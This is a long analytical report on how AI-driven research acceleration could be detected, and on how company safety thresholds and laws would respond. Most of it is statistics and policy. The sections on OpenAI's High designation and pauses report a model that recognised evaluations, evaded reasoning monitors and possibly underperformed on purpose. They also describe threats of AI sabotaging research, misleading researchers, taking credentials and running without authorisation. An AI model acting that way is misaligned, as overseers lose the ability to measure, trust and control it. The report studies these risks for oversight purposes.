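In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case like the last row. If computers double in speed every two years, and AI researchers running on them take over the work, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. If the times keep halving, they add up to four years, including the first two.

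Ord doubts that generation times can shrink towards zero. An AI system can redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but improving the main stage of training takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. The fast improvements affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so he expects them to run out if nothing else changes.

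Eth and Davidson, writing before Ord's essay, argued that retraining would delay an explosion but not prevent it, provided every run is somewhat shorter than the last. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could cut the length of a run to a third and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more powerful model. Companies choose the length of a run partly by weighing an earlier finish against a better model, and rapid progress would make them favour an earlier finish.

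Generation times don't have to shrink quickly for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. If the first generation takes three months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, they all fit into 30 months. But the nineteenth would have to take less than two weeks, and the forty-fourth less than a day. If two weeks is the practical minimum, this pattern breaks down after about two years. Ord accepts that generation times could fall a long way, and the dispute is about where they would stop falling.

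Without that path, progress could still accelerate for a long time. If capability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next, 30 percent the month after, and so on, it would rise about 310-fold in a year but never reach infinity. Smooth equations produce this kind of faster-than-exponential growth only in special cases, but if each trip takes a minimum time, it is the normal result whenever the gain per trip grows more than in proportion to capability. Ray Kurzweil, the futurist most associated with the word "singularity", also preferred such a curve, because he found it hard to explain how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

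Growth of this kind meets the definition of a self-sustaining acceleration, so Ord's result rules out much less than it may seem to. Ord also says the acceleration might end if generation times reach a minimum and each generation then raises capability by a constant percentage. Growth would then be a steady exponential, much faster than before, until it approached some ceiling. Even a simple tenfold speed-up would produce a decade's worth of progress each year.

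Ord concludes that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out growth reaching infinity without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, because the outcome depends on the curve's entire future course. A loop strength above one is some evidence, but he would also want to know how that strength is changing and how far generation times can fall. A self-sustaining acceleration is easier to establish, because Cunningham and colleagues define it by the loop's strength at a particular time. Measuring that strength could show that an acceleration was under way, but not how long it would last.

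### Observations that would settle each dispute

Laboratories could make most of the necessary observations without stopping their growth. A company could give a group of AI agents a fixed set of chips and record how long each doubling of efficiency took. It could also test every new algorithm at several sizes, as Gundlach and colleagues did with the transformer. Ord suggests requiring laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main stage of training and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Results close to a threshold would be inconclusive, because small measurement errors could reverse the conclusion about whether acceleration would continue.

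| Dispute | Acceleration would probably continue if … | It would probably fade if … |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | With fixed chips, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last | Each doubling takes longer |
| Labour and chips | Extra AI labour keeps raising output on full-scale problems without extra chips | Output levels off until chips are added |
| Dependence on scale | Researchers with a fixed compute budget keep finding large gains | New algorithms help only in larger training runs |
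| Spurts | AI is reducing every major part of the cost of training | The parts AI can't improve make up a growing share of the cost |
| Narrow and broad capability | Work that only experts or later events can judge improves faster too | Only coding, mathematics and similar tasks speed up |
| Generation time | The time between generations keeps falling | It stops falling, and each generation brings the same percentage gain |

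## How soon a change could be seen in the data

These signs are useful only if they appear early enough for someone to act on them. In the earlier example with a loop strength of 1.2, the equation reaches infinity after about 4.5 years, so a sign that took two years to appear would leave about 2.5 years to act. Experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about how likely such an acceleration is, but *When AI Builds AI*, the workshop report by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, calls increasingly automated AI research "a potential source of major strategic surprise."

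Capability scores are the most widely watched sign, but detecting a change in them is slow. Only a few models a year set a new record, every score has a margin of error, and analysts usually pick the date of a suspected change after seeing the scores.

### Dating the acceleration of 2024

The claim that AI progress sped up in April 2024 illustrates these problems. Epoch AI started with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, and kept only the 17 that had the highest ECI score to date when they came out. It then tried 5,000 possible dates for a change in the trend, fitted two straight lines that met at each date, and chose the date with the smallest total squared error. The best fit was 8 April 2024, with the top score rising 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after.

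A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has more parameters. Epoch AI therefore compared the two using AIC and BIC, standard scores that penalise extra parameters. The bent line scored better on both, with evidence ratios of about 13 to 1 on AIC and about 6 to 1 on BIC. Epoch AI also drew 2,000 random samples from the 17 points, with repeats allowed, and the bent line scored better in 90 percent of them on AIC and about 80 percent on BIC.

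A change is fairly likely, but its date and size are much less certain. The 90 percent interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date and from 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the slopes. Even this precision required 20 months of data after the estimated change.

Searching through many dates also raises the risk of a false alarm. If the search is equivalent to five independent tests, each with a 5 percent risk of finding a bend where none exists, the overall risk is 23 percent. AIC and BIC count the date as one more parameter, which probably penalizes the search too little. Resampling the real scores shows whether a few models drive the result, but not how often a steady trend would produce a bend by chance. A better check would be to generate artificial scores along a straight line, with realistic errors, and run the whole search on them. METR's time horizons also started growing faster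 in 2024, which is some evidence that the bend is real, although the two measures cover many of the same models.

The estimated date also depends on the assumed shape of the curve. If scores jump and then rise faster than before, a method that doesn't allow jumps will tend to date the change too early. For example, if scores rose by 8 points a year until September 2024, then jumped by 3 points and rose by 15 a year, the second line extended backwards would meet the first in April, about five months before the jump. The first reasoning models could therefore have caused the change even though they came out on 12 September 2024, more than three weeks after Epoch AI's interval ends.

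Epoch AI's later study did allow for a jump. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier scores and tested how well each predicted the next six months. The best overall was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with the reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Several curves that steepen continuously did about as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. It also had to correct for release schedules, because more frequent releases can make progress look faster when it isn't.

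### When a doubled pace would stand out

A large change is easier to see. Suppose the ECI had been rising by 15 points a year and the pace increased to 28.5, a ratio of 1.9 like the one METR estimated for Anthropic. The gap between new models and the old trend would grow by about 1.1 points a month. If models' scores vary around the trend with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the gap would reach two standard deviations, or 3 points, in just under three months.

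But a single jump looks the same at first. The table shows how far above the old trend each model would be if a company released one every three months.

| Months after the change | If the pace has risen for good | If there was a single jump |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.4 points | 3.4 points |
| 6 | 6.8 points | 3.4 points |
| 9 | 10.1 points | 3.4 points |
| 12 | 13.5 points | 3.4 points |

To tell the two apart, an analyst has to compare later releases with the first. Each score has some error, and the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. By the second release, a lasting change has added another 3.4 points, or 1.6 standard deviations, which could still be chance. By the third, it has added 6.8 points, or 3.2 standard deviations. A doubled pace would therefore look unusual after about three months and lasting after about nine.

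These figures assume the analyst knows the old trend exactly. Epoch AI's interval for the slope after 2024 runs from 13 to 18 points a year, so extending that line by a year could introduce an error of two or three points. The assumed scatter may also be too small. Epoch AI's published statistics imply that models' scores typically differed from its fitted lines by nearly 3 points, though the early models, which have few test results, probably account for much of that. With a scatter of 3 points, the first warning would take more than five months and confirmation about a year.

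False alarms are also likely if people react to every surprising model. A single model has only about a 2 percent chance of landing at least two standard deviations above the trend by luck, but if eight models come out in a year, the chance that at least one does is 17 percent.

In the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview performed better than Anthropic's trend predicted. Todd found three explanations more plausible than a research feedback loop: a fluke, a company catching up, or an unusually large training run that Anthropic couldn't repeat. To settle the matter, Todd listed signs to watch over the next three months, including whether Mythos would reach an 80 percent time horizon of about six hours. METR estimated three hours, which counted against an acceleration. But METR later estimated that an acceleration had been under way at Anthropic since October 2025.

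Even a change that lasts for years may be temporary. METR's original report suggested, from only six models, that time horizons had been growing faster since 2024. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, METR's next major update confirmed this, with horizons doubling about every three and a half months instead of every seven. But the post predicted a return to the old pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. Even without a self-sustaining loop, two years at the faster pace would leave horizons about ten times longer than the old trend implied.

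### A loop just above the threshold

Crossing the threshold for self-sustaining growth may not change the pace much at first. In the first section's example, efficiency starts out growing fast enough to triple in a year, and all outside inputs stay fixed from then on. If the ECI gains 6.5 points for each increase of 1 in the natural logarithm of efficiency, the index would rise as follows.

| Time since the freeze | Points gained at a loop strength of 1 | Points gained at 1.2 | Difference |
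|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.6 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 year | 7.1 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 18 months | 10.7 | 13.0 | 2.3 |
| 2 years | 14.3 | 18.8 | 4.5 |
| 3 years | 21.4 | 35.0 | 13.6 |

With a scatter of 1.5 points, the accelerating loop would take about 20 months to move two standard deviations away from the steady one. After a year, a loop with a strength of 0.8, which eventually fades, would be only 0.7 points below the steady one. The fading and accelerating loops would then be about 1.6 points apart, which is roughly the error in a single model's score.

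Nobody knows the starting pace exactly. A steady loop growing 3.5-fold a year would have the same score after twelve months as the accelerating loop that began at threefold. If the analyst fits the slope to the data, a straight line stays within about one point of the accelerating curve for the full two years.

Real companies also keep buying chips. If training compute grew 4.6-fold in a year instead of fourfold, that alone would add the same 0.9 points as the stronger loop. An outsider relying on estimates of training compute could easily miss the difference between those growth rates.

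A capability curve alone can show a large change of pace within about a year, but not its cause. The curve may take two years or more to show whether the loop is above or below the threshold. A trial comparing two models could in principle show within months whether the loop is near the threshold, which is a good reason to measure it directly.

### Late, missing and revised scores

The calculations above start when a model has a score, but outsiders often wait longer to see one. The Indian Express reports that in July Anthropic finished training one of the unreleased models in METR's assessment. The model was still unreleased in November, so the public record was more than three months behind. METR also found an unreleased model from 2022, which shows that some models may never enter the public record. The months spent training a model add to the delay.

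Tests can also become too easy to measure the change. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to reach their ceiling within one to three years, and they become less precise well before a model gets everything right. In the kind of formula Epoch AI uses for its mathematics index, a model's ability rises with the logarithm of its odds of answering correctly. On a test of 100 equally hard problems, the standard error of the ability estimate is 0.2 for a model that answers half of them correctly, about 0.5 at 95 percent and 1.0 at 99 percent.

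The same problem led METR to warn in May 2026 that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. Todd notes that the longest task took people 30 hours, while Mythos's other scores suggested a 50 percent horizon of about 40 hours. If horizons doubled every four months, they would go from 16 hours to 30 in less than four months, so the suite could measure little further progress. Results from METR's harder suite came about six months after the warning.

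Even below the ceiling, estimates for single models are rough. Epoch AI lists METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. That range covers about 14 months of progress at the same pace. Estimates also depend on the chosen success rate. Readers commenting on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to be far above the earlier trend at 50 percent success but was roughly on it at 80 percent, and some suspected noise in the 50 percent figure.

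Published scores also change later. In a newer table, Epoch AI raised the score of an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.6 points and moved its release date back by nine days. Even this small change in score is about two-thirds of the difference that a loop strength of 1.2 would make in a year.

Errors in the scale can be larger. Todd had heard that Anthropic set its version of the index using the wrong release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made its later scores too high. Such an error stretches every slope by the same factor, so it wouldn't affect METR's ratio of 1.9, but it would distort comparisons of Anthropic's points per year with Epoch AI's.

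### Leading and lagging indicators

Signs from inside the research process should appear earlier. Leading indicators change before capability speeds up, and lagging indicators change afterwards. The delays below are rough estimates, counted from when AI starts to contribute more to research.

| Indicator | Type | Likely delay | Risk of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | Leading | None; scores may rise years before | High: models can pass tests before they do much real research |
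| Amount of code merged | Leading | Weeks | High: code can grow much faster than useful research |
| Staff surveys | Leading | Weeks | High: samples are small and people misjudge their own gains |
| AI labour's share of research spending | Leading | Weeks to months | Moderate: companies may buy AI labour that achieves little |
| Trials of research output with a better model | Leading | Months | Low, if the trial is large enough |
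| Capability scores inside a company | Lagging | 3 months to train a model, then 3 to 9 to confirm a change | Moderate: a single jump can look like a new trend |
| Public capability scores | Lagging | Several months more | Moderate, for the same reason |
| AI revenue and computing prices | Lagging | Months to a year | High: market share and demand also affect them |
| National productivity and capital's share of income | Lagging | Years to decades | Moderate: other technologies and policies affect them |

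The fastest indicators are mostly the least reliable, but slower ones can mislead too. Computing prices had been falling by about 30 percent a year until early 2026. According to Todd, they then rose 30 percent in four months. The rise could mean that AI labour was becoming more valuable to laboratories, or that customers wanted more coding agents.

Combining indicators helps, provided they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose a real change has a 10 percent chance of occurring in a given quarter, and an indicator detects 80 percent of real changes but also gives a false alarm in 20 percent of quarters without one. After one alarm, the chance of a real change is 31 percent. If a second, independent indicator with the same error rates also gives an alarm, the chance rises to 64 percent. Combining staff surveys with code counts would help much less, because enthusiasm for a new coding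 tool can raise both. Combining a survey with a randomised trial would work better.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) worked out what signs would appear in ordinary economic statistics if information technology were about to make growth accelerate sharply, and looked for them. In one version of his model, the number of workers stays constant while computers, software and similar capital improve by 10 percent a year. Businesses can substitute this capital for labour fairly easily (the elasticity of substitution is 1.25), so capital receives a growing share of income and growth speeds up.

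In Nordhaus's simulation, growth takes about 70 years to become explosive. The growth rate would give little warning for most of that time, so he also looked for other signs. A working draft of his paper reports the results for the United States, with data to about 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
|---|---|
| Capital substitutes easily for labour | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | No |
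| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, slowly |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No |
| Information technology's share of all capital is rising | Yes, slowly |
| Productivity growth is rising in industries that use information technology | No |

For the two positive results, Nordhaus extrapolated the trend to estimate when growth might exceed 20 percent a year, his threshold for a singularity. In the simulation, growth passes that threshold once capital receives about 80 percent of income, which would happen around 2100 if capital's share kept rising at its recent rate. Extrapolating the other result gave a date more than a century away.

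His method has an advantage over reading a curve after the event, because the model fixes in advance which way each measure should move. He also saw that rising productivity growth would be weak evidence by itself, since it could have other causes, as could a steeper capability curve. But a straight-line forecast will give too late a date for an accelerating process.

The model also leaves out the feedback loop in AI research. *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post about the paper, points out that growth accelerates in the model even though the rate of innovation never changes. The post counts four of the six predictions as having the wrong sign. That is evidence against the mechanism Nordhaus tested in the years he studied, but not much evidence about a loop inside a few companies, whose research could accelerate long before the change appeared in national statistics.

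### Markers that forecasters set in advance

Setting a marker in advance prevents analysts from choosing the date or the measure that suits their conclusion. In a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests, about a threefold acceleration. This was defined as effective compute growing, in some two-year period before 2029, by at least the same factor as in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. For example, if effective compute had grown tenfold a year over those six years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year for two years.

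The pilot defined effective compute by how much more computing power a team would have needed to match the newer model using the older algorithms, if it had about three months to adapt them to the larger scale. Because no benchmark covers such different models, a hypothetical panel of experts would compare the models' economic value.

The experts gave a median probability of 20 percent and the superforecasters 8 percent. When asked to assume that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters raised their median to 18 percent, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5 percent. Both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, because many of them already expected this by 2027. METR cautions that the sample was small and that some participants seem to have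 understood the questions differently.

This marker would confirm a dramatic acceleration but give almost no warning of one. A two-year period starting in October 2025 wouldn't end until October 2027. The marker would also miss a lasting doubling of the pace, because it requires a tripling. Effective compute also includes purchased chips, so a spending boom could meet the standard without a feedback loop, although the forecasters thought a sharp acceleration in physical computing power unlikely.

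Other forecasts have used shorter deadlines. A survey by the AI Digest asked people to predict AI progress during 2025. Epoch AI reports that about half of the survey concerned benchmarks related to AI research, and the rest covered real-world effects such as revenue and cyberattacks. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel that includes leading AI scientists, economists and staff of frontier companies. Asking the same people repeatedly can show when their opinions change, but those opinions may just follow the latest model release.

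Even a one-year marker can quickly become useless. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a METR researcher says that forecasts made on 14 January 2026 for the whole year already seemed much too conservative a month later, at least for software engineering. When models beat a forecast this easily, the forecast may simply have been too low. For a marker to help detect acceleration, forecasters would have to write down two numbers, one for the old trend continuing and one for a faster pace, that differ by more than the error in a single model's score.

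## Thresholds already written by companies and governments

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety policy with thresholds for AI that speeds up or takes over AI research, and they have promised to act when they reach them. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced, a week apart, that each had crossed one of its own thresholds.

The thresholds concern how fast AI improves or how much research it can do. None depends on whether progress would keep accelerating if outside inputs stopped growing. A company could therefore cross one without having a self-sustaining loop, or have such a loop for years without crossing one. Governments have mostly tied legal duties to the size of training runs and companies.

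### The wording of the company thresholds

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels of capability, High, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, which could open unprecedented new ones. Under the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches High in AI self-improvement if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable "mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules, but the company still used the two levels in November.

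A model can reach Critical in either of two ways. The leading sign is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging sign is a model that causes "a generational model improvement" in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example is completing the step from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace. At 15 ECI points a year, twenty weeks of progress is about 6 points, so the lagging sign amounts to roughly 6 points every four weeks, or 75 a year.

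That conversion is only a guess at what OpenAI means. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, objects that the company has not defined a generational improvement, has no measure for comparing one release with another and does not specify how long "several months" is. If a generation were 4 ECI points instead of 6, the required pace would fall to about 50 points a year, and at 8 points it would rise above 100. Three months at the required speed would produce about three generations, and six months would produce six or seven.

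Anthropic's threshold is much lower. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes it as AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The threshold specifies the cause as well as the pace, so a doubling that came from buying more chips wouldn't count.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) sets separate thresholds for acceleration and automation. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate. An earlier edition gave a doubling of that rate as an example, but the September 2025 edition gives no number. A model reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

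| Threshold | Operative test | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A "mid-career research engineer assistant" for every researcher | Help with research |
| OpenAI, Critical (leading sign) | "a superhuman research-scientist agent" | Automation |
| OpenAI, Critical (lagging sign) | A generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months | Speed |
| Anthropic | AI doubles the pace of progress | Speed and its cause |
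| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI makes progress substantially faster than before | Speed and its cause |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can replace any team that improves AI, at similar cost | Automation |

Like I. J. Good's argument, the automation tests don't account for the possibility that even a superhuman research agent could run short of chips or new ideas.

### What a company must do on crossing

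OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At Critical, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards to use. If a model reaches Critical for self-improvement, OpenAI must also halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet its Critical standard. The forum post calls this a built-in escape hatch, presumably because OpenAI itself would write the specification that ended the halt.

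OpenAI has already released a model that it judged to be at the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, GPT-6 Astra, but limited access to its most powerful cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says a model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a high-level goal. A Critical rating for self-improvement might likewise lead to restrictions and a delay instead of a lasting stop. But restricting customers would do little about this risk, because it arises from the company's own research.

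Anthropic's policy once committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that a February rewrite removed this pledge, so Anthropic would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. It would struggle to claim such a lead now, since its Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were level on Epoch AI's index in November.

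Anthropic also has a commercial reason to continue. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's share prospectus as making recursive self-improvement its core business plan and warning that it will lose to rivals otherwise. He also concludes that Anthropic won't slow down alone.

UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic does not currently expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build future frontier models without meaningful human oversight or understanding. The company was considering a policy change to keep people in control of that work. In the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish said that Anthropic's forthcoming report on its progress would include new steps to strengthen safety and security.

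Google DeepMind promises to review a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before it releases a model that has reached one of its thresholds. For its thresholds on AI research, it also promises this review before large-scale use inside the company. That makes sense because a model could speed up research for months before any customer used it.

### OpenAI's High designation

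OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, reports that no model in the GPT-5.6 family reached the High threshold for self-improvement. On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the less capable GPT-6.2 Sol. In its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI determined that Astra met the High threshold and Sol did not. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card as calling Astra the first such model that OpenAI was deploying externally, which leaves open whether an internal model had reached High earlier.

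OpenAI assessed self-improvement with five tests, in two stages.

| Test | What the model has to do | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find out why a real OpenAI experiment failed, from its code and logs | Initial |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a small program that does a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip, with the same result | Initial |
| NanoGPT | Reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy | Secondary |
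| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a trained model on one task within a fixed budget of time and compute | Secondary |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Build a model from competition data and make predictions on examples it hasn't seen | Secondary |

Mowshowitz calls the rise in the NanoGPT score a huge jump. METR's agents had levelled off on a similar task after a few thousand dollars of spending, so the result supports the suspicion that this plateau applied only to the models METR tested. PostTrainBench Lite is the closest of the five to the fixed-input test because it holds time and compute constant. But it covers only one improvement to one model, so it can't show whether the improved model would speed up the next improvement.

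All five tests set either a goal that a computer can check or a problem with a known cause. They do not cover choosing a research question or deciding when to abandon a project, which people still do better. Mowshowitz thinks the tests are too few to give a full picture but good enough when OpenAI combines them with its experience of using the model.

OpenAI's staff survey gives another rough check. The High definition, a mid-career engineer for every researcher, would about double the research staff. The survey answers implied that coding agents were worth a 1.7-fold increase in headcount, which is fairly close. This is still far from doubling research effort, because the assistants would share the same chips. The High designation is therefore compatible with Naam's view that the loop is weak.

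The new model's behaviour also makes its scores harder to trust. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading some tests of whether monitors can follow its reasoning. Mowshowitz suspects that it did worse on biology tests, deliberately or not, because it sensed that it was being evaluated, though he says only that this best fits the mixed results. If a model can hide its ability, a low score isn't good evidence that it is below a threshold. A high score is harder to fake, so the problem affects Sol's rating more than Astra's.

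OpenAI responded to the designation with more monitoring for misaligned behaviour and stronger containment during internal training and evaluation. Its threat model includes an AI system that corrupts research by altering test results, producing unsuitable training data or misleading researchers about experiments. This sabotage could look like ordinary work and cause no immediate harm, but weaken the safety measures for later models. The threat model also includes research agents that obtain credentials or model weights and run without authorisation. These dangers arise when AI does research, even if research isn't getting faster.

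The designation didn't cause OpenAI's recent pause in training. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't stay within its authorisation reliably enough, and resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access. None of the 2026 pauses described earlier began because a company crossed a self-improvement threshold.

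### Anthropic's determination

Anthropic changed its public position within a few weeks. In an amended prospectus, it warned that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, though UA.News reports that the company had not identified any current model as exceeding that threshold. On 10 November, in a second amendment quoted by Zinner, Anthropic said that it had now met the threshold. It reached this conclusion from the general speed of its progress and the abilities it expects later models to have, not from anything it had seen current models do.

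A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the card covers one model and the filing covers the direction of the company's research. But the policy is easier to enforce if everyone knows whether the threshold applies to individual models or to the company as a whole. A threshold for individual models can miss an acceleration that many models produce together, while a company-wide threshold doesn't identify which release to hold back.

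Ajeya Cotra of METR had reached a similar conclusion before Anthropic did. Mowshowitz quotes her as writing, after METR's report appeared on 5 November, that it "looks like" Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. She based this on the policy and METR's findings about the past year. Anthropic relied partly on a forecast, so its decision confirms her conclusion but not her reasoning.

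METR's public figures are not enough to tell whether the doubling had already happened. They imply that the pace was about 1.9 times the old one and would have been about 1.2 times without AI's added help, so AI multiplied it by about 1.6. Anthropic fell short if the policy requires AI alone to double the pace. But Cotra reads the policy as requiring a doubled pace that AI could plausibly have caused, and on that reading Anthropic was at the threshold or very near it.

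| Measured acceleration | AI's share of the gain | Factor due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 50% | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 2.4 | 80% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 80% | 2.1 |

METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it measures the difficulty of benchmarks. A threshold of 2 falls within that range, so honest analysts could disagree for months about whether it has been crossed. According to UA.News, Anthropic admits that it has not always noticed a significant acceleration promptly and may fail to do so again. The company avoids waiting for a clear measurement by basing its decision on expected models, but outsiders can't check its forecast, especially while the evidence on what is driving the acceleration remains redacted.

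### How late a speed threshold is

A doubling or a fivefold speed-up is a late sign of self-sustaining acceleration. In the report's equation, with outside inputs frozen and a loop strength above 1, efficiency reaches infinity after some time T. The growth rate at time t is its starting value divided by (1 − t/T), so it has doubled by half of T and risen fivefold by four-fifths of T, whatever the loop strength. In the table, the starting pace is again one that would triple efficiency in a year, and "several months" is taken to mean three.

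| Loop strength | Pace has doubled | Pace is five times as fast | Formula reaches infinity | Time left after three months at five times the pace or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 55 months | 87 months | 109 months | 19 months |
| 1.2 | 27 months | 44 months | 55 months | 8 months |
| 1.5 | 11 months | 17 months | 22 months | 6 weeks |

The loop is self-sustaining from the first day in every row. The last columns show how little of the acceleration is left to act on once the lagging sign of Critical appears. They aren't forecasts, because real growth would meet some limit before infinity. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* makes the same case against OpenAI's policy as the forum post and argues that both signs of Critical come too late. The other sign, a model that already does AI research better than the best people, also gives little advance warning.

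At five times the 2024 pace, scores would pull away from the old trend by about 5 ECI points a month, which ordinary error in a model's score could hardly hide. The same error can hide the difference between 1.7 and 2 times the old pace for a long time. Once the change has happened, OpenAI's test is therefore easier to verify than Anthropic's, provided OpenAI settles what it is measuring, but Anthropic's gives more time to respond.

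Training time could delay the lagging sign further. If a new leading model takes about three months to train, as Forethought assumed, a company can't finish one every four weeks by training them one after another. It could overlap several runs or add improvements after the main training, as OpenAI did with its reasoning models. Otherwise, research could become much faster while the company kept finishing new generations at about the same rate.

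Speed thresholds can also be met when progress is not self-sustaining. Suppose AI tools doubled Anthropic's pace of progress, but the feedback loop was weak and the pace stayed doubled only because the company kept adding chips and staff. Anthropic would meet its threshold, yet progress would slow once the company stopped growing. The threshold may still be useful, since a doubled pace halves the time available for safety work whether or not it sustains itself.

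### Duties under existing law

The European Union's AI Act relies mainly on training compute to identify general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. It presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses such a risk, if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also classify a model below that threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities justify it.

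Compute is a poor guide to acceleration from software. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, then after about two years developers can match a model at the 10^25 FLOP threshold with a tenth of the compute. A self-sustaining software loop would therefore produce increasingly capable models without crossing a new compute threshold. A company could also cross the threshold by buying chips, even if AI had contributed nothing to its research.

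The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that follow it to consider a model's ability to automate AI research when identifying systemic risks. It does not set a rate of progress at which they must act.

The act has a gap for models that stay inside a company. It doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its recitals also exclude a company's own model from the duties if it is used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Lawyers could dispute whether research on the next commercial model counts as purely internal. A laboratory could therefore use an unreleased model to double its research speed before it had a clear duty to tell the Commission about it.

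California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers internal use more directly. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. They must publish and follow a safety framework that addresses catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months.

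Under these duties, a company would have to report on faster research only if its assessment connected the speed-up to a catastrophic risk. The law defines that risk by possible outcomes, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping to make certain weapons, committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control. OpenAI's scenario of research agents that steal credentials and run without authorisation could connect faster research to such a risk, but a doubled ECI slope would not.

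SB 53 can also make a company's promise legally binding. If a developer includes a threshold for AI research in the framework it publishes under the law, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million when the developer doesn't comply. A threshold in a separate voluntary policy has less legal force. The law also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Because estimates of acceleration differ so widely, a company that chose a low estimate could probably rely on that exception.

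New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Lawmakers modelled its final version on California's law. An acceleration in AI progress isn't a safety incident, so it wouldn't trigger the reporting requirement on its own.

The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. According to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on 29 September. Its reported terms cover internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor could examine models used only inside a company, but none of these terms ties a duty to the speed of AI progress, and the accord has no legal force.

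| Law or accord | Main trigger | Does faster AI-driven research trigger a duty? | Models used only inside a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Training compute above 10^25 calculations | No, though the ability to automate AI research is a risk factor | Largely outside the act, with room for dispute |
| California's SB 53 | Training compute above 10^26 calculations and revenue above $500 million | Only if the company connects it to a catastrophic risk | Covered by the framework and regular summaries |
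| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Only through similar risk duties | Similar to California |
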